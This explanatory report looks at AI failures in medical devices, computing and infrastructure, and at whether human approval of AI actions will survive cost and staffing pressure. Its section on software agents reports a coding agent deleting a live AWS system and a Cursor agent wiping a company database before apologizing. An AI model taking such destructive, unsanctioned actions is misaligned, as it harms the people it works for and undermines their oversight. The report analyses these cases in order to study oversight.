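About a third of the reports, 319, concerned a laboratory system that identifies microbes by comparing measurements of a patient's sample with a library of known profiles. The result helps a doctor choose a treatment. Most of the reports describe a wrong identification, and many of these errors seem to come from limits in the library. A technician who doubted the result could have run another test, and a doctor could have noticed that the treatment didn't suit the symptoms. Only three reports record an injury. Babic and colleagues could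 not tell how dangerous the other errors were, or whether the AI was responsible for them.

Half of the 84 injury reports involved a blood glucose meter that its maker sells directly to consumers. The main complaint was incorrect readings. Often no professional reviewed a reading before the patient saw it, and the patient might have eaten sugar or taken insulin because of it. Babic and colleagues caution that the figures don't show that either product is worse than others, because nobody knows how often people used them and the manufacturers may report problems more diligently than their competitors.

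In another case, in January 2019, software that analyzes blood flow in the heart returned a negative result for a hospital patient, who later had serious chest pain and a CT scan. To count this as harm from bad advice, an investigator would have to show that the result was wrong and that the doctors would have acted differently without it.

Missed warnings are even less likely to appear in incident reports. If a patient got antibiotics too late because the Epic sepsis model missed the case, the hospital would probably record a late diagnosis rather than an AI incident. The researchers in Michigan found the model's misses only because they compared its alerts with every patient's outcome.

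### Software agents that deleted live systems

The clearest accounts of AI doing damage by acting come from ordinary computing, outside life-safety infrastructure. The AI in these incidents had permissions similar to those an agent would need to run equipment.

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro deleted and recreated part of it, causing a 13-hour interruption to a service that customers use to track their cloud spending. This account comes from four people who spoke to the Financial Times, as The Decoder reported. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* places the interruption in one region of mainland China. The engineers could have reviewed Kiro's plan before it ran. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that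 the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. In a statement quoted by Engadget, the company blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". According to CRN, it also called AI's involvement a coincidence and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

Both accounts could be accurate. Access controls determine what a software agent can do on its own, so a misconfigured control can give it a permission that nobody intended. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the same system. But an agent, unlike an ordinary script, can choose an action that its users hadn't considered. If companies classify every incident involving excessive permissions as user error, they will record very few incidents caused by AI, however often agents do damage.

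Employees also described a second incident, involving another Amazon AI tool. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon said this incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and the company later held an engineering meeting. Several engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, so AI may be only part of the explanation.

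In April 2026, a coding agent in the tool Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds and then produced an apology, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). Nobody can reliably read, understand and stop a command in nine seconds, so a person watching would have offered little protection. The company could have denied the agent permission to delete the database, or kept a backup that the agent couldn't reach. A utility can likewise deny a model permission to close a breaker, but no backup can reverse a line worker's death by electrocution.

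### The November 2026 outages

In November 2026, several large computer systems failed within a week, and many people suspected AI. Mathis (2026) expressed that suspicion in the headline *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) is more cautious.

Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on November 11. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights from taking off across the US for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. By November 17, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had also had problems. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI and agents as the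 cause of its outage and blamed a hidden defect in a network fix.

These outages therefore belong with the cases in which people suspected AI without evidence. People could easily have blamed AI for the mass disconnections of data centers from the grid too, if investigators hadn't traced them to conventional protection. The ground stop also differed from the insulin pump failures, because keeping a plane on the ground causes delays and cancellations but keeps passengers who haven't taken off safe.

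The Associated Press did find an indirect link to AI. AI tools had recently helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organizations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching. The NSA said the outage happened during scheduled routine maintenance. Clayton's explanation covered the NSA outage, not the grounded flights.

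Infrastructure operators face the same choice between patching quickly and testing first. Suppose a water company learns of a flaw in a control server. If it installs the fix today, there is a 3% chance that the fix stops the server. A week of testing would reduce that to 0.5%, but would leave a 1% chance that an attacker breaks in first. Patching today is the better choice if a break-in would cost more than 2.5 times as much as a stopped server. If AI doubles the chance of a break-in during that week to 2%, the threshold falls to 1.25 times. More companies would then be right to patch immediately, and more would have outages as a result, even if AI operated none of their equipment.

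### Attacks by people using AI

Someone breached an unclassified CIA system that autumn, and the Associated Press reported that it was unclear who was responsible. On December 5 the FBI warned that attackers had used AI against organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them at infrastructure organizations.

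The FBI didn't identify the victims or the attackers. Its warning, as Skinner describes it, concerns breached computers and stolen data, not damage to physical equipment. These attacks affect which permissions are worth granting, but they don't show what happens when a deployer lets its own model act, because AI was the attacker's tool.

The FBI gives general advice to look for suspicious activity, fix vulnerabilities and prevent unauthorized access. It doesn't mention read-only connections, but frequent attacks strengthen the case for them, because an intruder who takes over the AI system can't send commands to the plant through one.

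A deployer can estimate whether direct control is worth the risk of a hijacked model. Suppose direct control saves a water company $50,000 a year compared with having staff carry out the model's recommendations, and a hijacked model could cause $10 million of damage. Direct control pays only if the chance of a successful hijacking is below 0.5% a year. If limits and interlocks keep the damage to $1 million, the company can accept a chance of up to 5%. This calculation makes more sense for broken pumps than for injured people, because a company shouldn't trade people's safety for a lower electricity bill.

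A read-only connection still leaves the operator exposed to bad advice from a compromised model, which is another reason to give her independent readings.

### How many cases the records could miss

Medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but accidents involving AI are still hard to count from the public records.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. For 22 of those 43, the researchers found no matching report in the FDA's adverse event database or in safety notices from 18 European countries, though some reports may have used a different product name.

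The study also found that manufacturers had recalled 12% of the devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2% of standalone software. This difference doesn't establish that AI that acts is riskier than AI that advises, because Ren and colleagues don't sort devices that way, and many machines with hardware, such as scanners, only produce information. Hardware can also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Among the recalled devices, the most common type of reported problem concerned how people used them, which suggests that counting only software faults would miss many of the failures.

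Many reports are too incomplete to establish whether AI played a part. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports about AI devices. Its reviewers judged 108 potentially related to AI and had too little information to decide about another 148. The share that might involve AI is therefore between 25% and 60%, depending on how many of the unclear reports are counted.

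Babic and colleagues found that none of the 943 reports they examined gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Only two reports recorded a death, and in both cases the details suggested the device was not the cause. The FDA's categories also describe a broken part better than a model that gradually becomes less accurate because its patients have changed.

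These gaps limit what anyone could conclude from finding no cases. Let *q* be the chance that an accident becomes public with enough detail to show that a learned model operated the equipment. If *n* such accidents have happened independently, then

chance that the records reveal none of them = (1 − *q*)^*n*

If the chance *q* that the records reveal any given accident is 10%, there is a 35% chance that they would reveal none of ten accidents and a 5% chance that they would reveal none of 28. An exhaustive search that found nothing therefore couldn't rule out a couple of dozen accidents. The 10% is an assumption, and the true figure probably varies a great deal between sectors.

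Much of what is known about an incident depends on what the deployer records. If the deployer logs only that a breaker opened, an investigator may blame the operator whose login the model was using.

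## Whether the boundaries will hold under competitive pressure

The public records contain no confirmed case of a learned model injuring someone by operating life-safety equipment, so accidents have given deployers little reason to change what AI systems may control. Over the next few years, costs, staffing and competitors will probably influence those decisions more than accidents do. Much of today's boundary depends on habit, voluntary guidance and company policy, which a manager can change quickly. The rest depends on licenses, product approvals and hardware, which are harder to change.

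### The case that they will erode

Employing a person to approve an AI system's commands costs money even when there is nothing to refuse. Staffing one position around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about 4.9 employees working 1,800 hours each. If each employee costs $150,000 a year, the position costs about $730,000. A deployer that already pays for the model can save that money only by removing the approver, and someone will suggest doing so after a few years without problems.

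A shortage of skilled staff can move the boundary without anyone deciding to. If a control room loses one of its four operators and can't replace her, the other three each have a third more recommendations to review. The written procedure still requires approval, but each review gets shorter.

Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for decisions that must be made faster than people can make them, and would require human approval for high-consequence decisions, such as how to restore service after a failure. But some decisions are both urgent and consequential. These are becoming more common on the grid as utilities connect batteries and data centers whose demand can change within seconds. Each of these connections gives a utility a sound engineering reason to let software act without waiting for approval.

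Suppliers can move the boundary for thousands of customers at once by shipping a control feature switched on by default. A chiller maker has a strong reason to do this if a rival advertises lower energy use. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI to December 2027, which also gives suppliers time to establish such defaults before those duties apply.

Finally, a good record encourages managers to let a model do more without approval, even if much of that record is due to the people checking it. Suppose a model makes 20 dangerous recommendations in a year and operators refuse 18 of them. A manager who looks only at the two that were carried out may expect two a year once operators no longer approve each action, when the real number would be 20.

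### The case that they will hold

A company that removes the approver saves wages every year but may have to pay for a rare and very expensive accident. If the accident would cost $100 million, saving $730,000 a year is worthwhile only if removing her raises the yearly chance of the accident by less than 0.73 percentage points. Liability also makes an approver useful as someone to blame, which is a reason to keep the approval step but not to give her enough time to review requests well.

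Insurance could make approval more valuable to deployers, but the new exclusions for generative AI, as Verisk describes them, make no exception for actions that a person has approved. So far, the exclusions give deployers little reason to keep human approval.

Certification is stronger than a voluntary promise to keep a human in the loop because it binds all competitors equally. If every maker of smoke control panels has to pass the same laboratory test, none can gain an advantage by skipping it. A company that keeps a voluntary promise may lose business to one that doesn't.

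Licensing also applies to everyone, but a regulator can withdraw the requirement. Legislators evidently thought US certification rules for railroad dispatchers and signal workers were at risk (Progressive Railroading, *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements*).

Physical limits on equipment are the hardest to change. A manager at a water company that is over budget can order someone to bypass an electronic interlock, but can't make a dosing pump deliver a poisonous dose if it is too small to do so. However, such limits weaken the argument for human approval. If the pump can't poison anyone, the company can reasonably ask why a person should approve each change of dose. Companies may therefore keep the physical limits but stop requiring approval.

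### Pressure without a competitor

A regulated utility usually has no direct rival, but it still has reasons to automate. Regulators typically let it charge customers for approved costs, and between reviews it keeps at least part of what it saves on wages. Reliability targets add to the pressure, because the utility's outage figures are better when software reconnects 2,000 homes within a minute than when the switching waits for a person's approval.

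Particle accelerators show a similar trend, even though most belong to research laboratories, which don't compete for customers the way data centers do. *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues, 2026) reports 29 responses from people at major facilities. About a third of the accelerators were at level 1 of 5, where software only assists the operators. Respondents expected almost 60% to reach level 4 by 2035, where the machine carries out all major procedures while people start and supervise them. None expected level 5, where routine operation needs no operator. These are forecasts on a rough scale, and when two people rated the same accelerator, their ratings differed by one level in four of six comparisons.

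| Sector | Main pressure to automate | Time to correct a mistake | Can people undo the result? | Who bears most of the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power grid | Cost and reliability targets | Less than a second to hours | Not once failures cascade | Customers and line workers |
| Water | Energy and staff costs | Minutes for dosing, hours for aeration | Not after people drink the water | Residents |
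| Hospitals | Staff time and cost | Seconds to days | Often not | Patients |
| Medical device makers | Rivals' features | Minutes to hours for insulin | Partly, with sugar or more insulin | Patients |
| Data center cooling | Rivals' prices | Minutes, or seconds with liquid cooling | Usually | Owner and its customers |
| Building heating and cooling | Energy bills | Minutes to hours | Usually | Occupants |

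Competition is least dangerous where the company that takes the risk also bears the harm. A data center owner that overheats its own servers loses computing time and perhaps customers, so it has a commercial reason to be careful. When an insulin pump causes low blood sugar, the user is harmed, and the maker faces consequences only through regulators, lawsuits and lost sales. A data center owner likewise has much less reason to worry about how its switch to backup power affects the grid. Voluntary restraint has worked poorly in protecting the grid, and NERC is now writing binding rules.

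### Elevators

Automatic elevators suggest that a boundary based mainly on custom can last for decades and still disappear. The industry had driverless elevators by 1900, but riders who walked in and saw no operator walked out again, according to an NPR story carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2015). Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* explains that operators stayed partly because passengers felt safer with them and partly because they still did essential tasks.

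A 1945 strike by New York's elevator operators kept 1.5 million office workers from work, according to WLRN (2015). The strike probably showed building owners how much they depended on their operators. Automatic elevators became common after roughly 50 years of resistance, according to Fortune (2024).

The comparison with elevators suggests that the boundaries will erode, but only for some uses of AI. Before elevators ran without operators, manufacturers had added safety bumpers on the doors and automatic stopping. The remaining decisions, such as which floor to visit next, could hardly hurt anyone. The same is true of a learned model that adjusts office temperatures within fixed limits, but a model that decides which neighborhood loses power could do serious harm.

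### Train crews

American train crews shrank from around five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s as technology improved, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Most trains still have two crew members, and the second job has survived a long legal dispute, largely over who has to prove what.

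In July 2013, a train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person crew minimum in 2016 but withdrew it in 2019 because accident data didn't establish that one-person crews were less safe. A court overturned the withdrawal in 2021, and in 2024 the agency adopted a two-person rule with exceptions.

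The agency still lacked good accident data. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) acknowledges that the agency couldn't put a monetary value on the rule's benefits. It cites other reasons for caution, including trains nearly three miles long and a 41% rise from 2013 to 2022 in the rate of accidents caused by human factors. But the main change was in the burden of proof. In 2019, the agency counted missing evidence in favor of one-person crews. Under the 2024 rule, a large railroad that wants a one-person crew must submit a risk assessment, accept public comments for 60 days and convince the agency that the operation would be at least as safe as one with a two-person crew.

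On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld a rule that generally requires two-person train crews, rejecting the argument that an agency needs robust quantitative data before it can act. National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* objects that one-person crews have been operating safely and that no substantial data show a need for two. The objection is serious because a rule adopted without such data may impose costs for no benefit. The rule partly answers it by collecting evidence, since railroads that receive special approval for one-person crews must report on their safety every year.

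The rule, which dates from the Biden administration, has also survived a change of president. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, a union, credits the Trump administration with defending it in court, but wants Congress to write a stronger version into law because a law is harder to repeal than an agency rule. Meanwhile, railroads are using the rule's exceptions. First Coast Railroad asked for permission to run one-person crews, according to PolicyRisk's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

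For most AI uses in this field, nobody has assigned the burden of proof. A developer that wants to put a learned model inside a certified safety function has to show that the model is safe, but a building owner can usually let one control ordinary ventilation without showing anything. The boundary is likely to hold better for certified safety functions, regardless of the actual risks.

### Track inspection

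Rules written in 1971 require railroads to have people inspect their tracks. Railroads now also use machines that measure the track automatically, and they want to send inspectors less often. Utilities and hospitals face a similar choice about whether to let a tool that once supplemented human work partly replace it.

The Federal Railroad Administration has gone back and forth on permission. According to its 2025 decision letter, it gave BNSF, a large freight railroad, a waiver in January 2021, refused Norfolk Southern a similar one in 2022 and ended the remaining test programs. Under its previous head, the agency also proposed a rule to keep automated inspections from eliminating jobs, according to FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks*.

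In December 2025 the agency allowed less frequent human inspections. Railroads had asked to go from two a week to two a month, citing tests in which they said safety improved, and got a somewhat smaller reduction, according to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*. Senator Gillibrand's office had opposed the request in a 2025 letter, acknowledging that the machines are better at finding faults in the track's geometry but pointing out that inspectors also look for 17 other kinds of problem, such as broken ties and objects on the line.

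A railroad automatically loses part of the permission and has to return to the normal inspection schedule if defects exceed set thresholds, according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*. Railroads must also report defect rates and derailments. Four large railroads began using the new arrangement between spring and August 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether the thresholds work.

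### Airline pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly alone during part of the cruise while the other sleeps, which they see as a possible step toward single-pilot flights. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, managed an EU-funded research project on whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The project concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate equal safety with current cockpits. Its concerns included the lone pilot falling ill or becoming drowsy, the other pilot being slow to think clearly after waking, and the loss of cross-checks between the two. The agency had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

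EASA hasn't ruled out the idea permanently. It wants manufacturers to develop cockpits that reduce workload and detect when a pilot is incapacitated, then prove the benefit on normal flights with two pilots. Hospitals and utilities could likewise gather evidence about a model while people still do their full jobs, and only then decide whether they need fewer people.

Rail and aviation offer only limited reassurance about other sectors. Both have national or international safety regulators and well-organized workforces, and everyone can see how many people are in a cockpit. It is much harder to tell how many recommendations a tired control-room operator reads.

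### The permission that California withdrew

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways. On November 5, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and on November 6 another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

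The regulator acted within a week, before anyone was hurt, and withdrew only part of Waymo's permission, so the cars kept running on surface streets. They may return to the freeways once the company shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix and Miami, where California has no authority. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company planned to keep testing with trained specialists.

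Waymo's cars had already driven into construction zones on May 18, which led to restrictions and corrective measures, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Those measures evidently hadn't been enough. A deployer that restores a model's permission after an incident should therefore test the model in the situation that caused the incident, and preferably in several similar ones.

Several conditions made the withdrawal easy, and many uses of AI in infrastructure lack them. Waymo needed a permit, which could be withdrawn. People filmed one of the cars in public. Passengers could take another route or another car. By contrast, no agency issues a permit for the model in a hospital's chiller, and hardly anyone outside the plant room would notice its errors.

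The deployer also has to be able to operate without the model. If a utility has cut its control room from five operators to two, and those two are out of practice, a regulator that orders it to switch off the model might create a greater danger than the model did. A regulator can withdraw permission much more easily while the deployer can still operate without the model.

### When withholding automation costs lives

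Keeping a person in charge can be less safe than automation. Protective relays and closed-loop insulin systems already outperform manual control. If a learned model would do a task better than people, requiring human approval for every action could lead to injuries or deaths among patients and workers that the model would have prevented.

Deaths that a model might have prevented are easy to overlook. If a model kills someone, investigators may identify it as the cause, and newspapers will report it. But few people will ask whether a model would have acted sooner when a patient dies because a tired nurse adjusted a drug too late. This difference in attention can keep a boundary in place after the evidence favors relaxing it.

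Handing every plant to a model at once can do more harm than good on average, even if the model is probably better than the operators. Suppose operators' mistakes and delays kill ten people a year across a group of plants. There is a 70% chance that giving the model control would reduce this to six, and a 30% chance that it would raise it to 20. On average, the change would prevent 2.8 deaths a year (0.7 × 4) and cause 3 (0.3 × 10), a net increase of 0.2.

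A trial at a tenth of the plants would expose far fewer people, but it would produce too few deaths to show which estimate was right. The expected number would be one a year with operators and either 0.6 or two with the model. The trial would have to count less serious events, such as how often dangerous pressure triggers the interlock.

Companies can also usually combine people and machines rather than choose between them. In track inspection, the safest arrangement may be to run the machines and keep every human inspection, because each finds faults that the other misses. But that saves no labor, and labor savings often pay for the machines. A company that argues for automation on safety grounds should be able to explain why it also needs to remove the people.

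### What evidence would justify wider permission

An accident-free record is rarely long enough to show that a plant is safe. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a major accident is below 0.73% a year, a plant would need about 410 years without one. Forty identical plants could together accumulate those years in about ten, but by then the supplier would have replaced the AI model many times.

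A live comparison would give more useful evidence if the model and the existing method took turns under similar conditions, as in the cooling trials with Trane. Besides the energy saved, the deployer should count how often temperatures or pressures leave their limits, how often the interlock acts and how often staff take over. It should also record every recommendation before anyone reviews it to measure the model's own errors, because a careful operator who corrects them makes the model look safer than it is.

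The evidence has to apply to the permission the deployer wants to grant. A year of adjusting pump speeds well isn't evidence that a model can decide when to stop a pump. If the supplier changes the model, the deployer should repeat at least the tests whose results the change could affect. The deployer should also test the fallback before removing an approver.

Even good evidence justifies only conditional permission for a model to act without approval. A water company could let a model adjust chlorine within a narrow band and set a tripwire like the one for track inspection. For example, if the interlock stopped the dosing pump twice in a month, every change would again need approval until engineers found the cause. The company should set that threshold before it gets used to the savings.

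### What to expect by 2030

The boundary will probably move furthest where mistakes unfold slowly, can be reversed and mostly affect the deployer, and least where a regulator or laboratory must approve the change beforehand. The sectors are therefore likely to develop quite differently.

| Sector | Likely by 2030 | What would show this to be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Learned models adjust batteries and local voltage by themselves; operators still approve most planned switching of high-voltage lines | A large utility lets a learned model open transmission breakers without approval |
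| Water | Models run pumps and aeration within fixed limits; chemical dosing changes more slowly | Companies widely remove conventional dosing limits, or regulators require approval for routine pump changes |
| Hospitals | Most acute-care models still advise; routine prescription renewals lose case-by-case review in some places | Hospitals let learned models start drug infusions, or Utah returns its pilots to full review |
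| Data centers | AI control of cooling becomes ordinary; electrical protection stays conventional | Owners return to advisory cooling after failures, or let models change protection settings |
| Buildings | AI runs much of the heating and cooling; fixed rules still run fire and smoke systems | Owners commonly disable the AI, or a laboratory approves a smoke system that chooses its own sequence |

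The expectation for fire systems is the firmest, because the required tests depend on the same alarm producing the same response every time. The expectation for data center cooling is nearly as firm, since Google moved from advice to direct control years ago and others have followed. The expectation for hospitals is the least certain. Utah has set out a path to less review, but hospitals may leave an approved machine unused, as happened with Sedasys, and one widely reported death could stop a pilot. In electricity, expectations are more likely to prove wrong for the fast functions than for the slow ones, because approval was never practical for the fast ones.

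Some signs of erosion would appear before any formal change. One is an approval rate close to 100%, but a good model would also produce a high rate, so it has to be compared with the model's error rate. If 1% of recommendations are wrong and operators approve 99.9% of all recommendations, they refuse at most one in ten of the wrong ones. If only 0.1% are wrong, operators who catch every error could in principle have the same approval rate. An approval rate therefore reveals very little about oversight unless the deployer also reports an independent estimate of the error rate.

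Staff numbers alone can be misleading, because a company may merge two control rooms or move routine work elsewhere. Smaller control-room teams are a clearer warning if the number of recommendations stays the same or grows. A utility could publish the number of recommendations per operator per hour without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

Default settings may be the easiest sign for outsiders to check of whether the boundaries are holding. Anyone with two editions of a product's manual can compare which AI functions are on by default, what they may change and whether an update resets the customer's choices. If suppliers start shipping equipment with automatic control on and charge extra for an approval mode, many small deployers will end up with AI that acts without approval, even though their policies still call it advisory.
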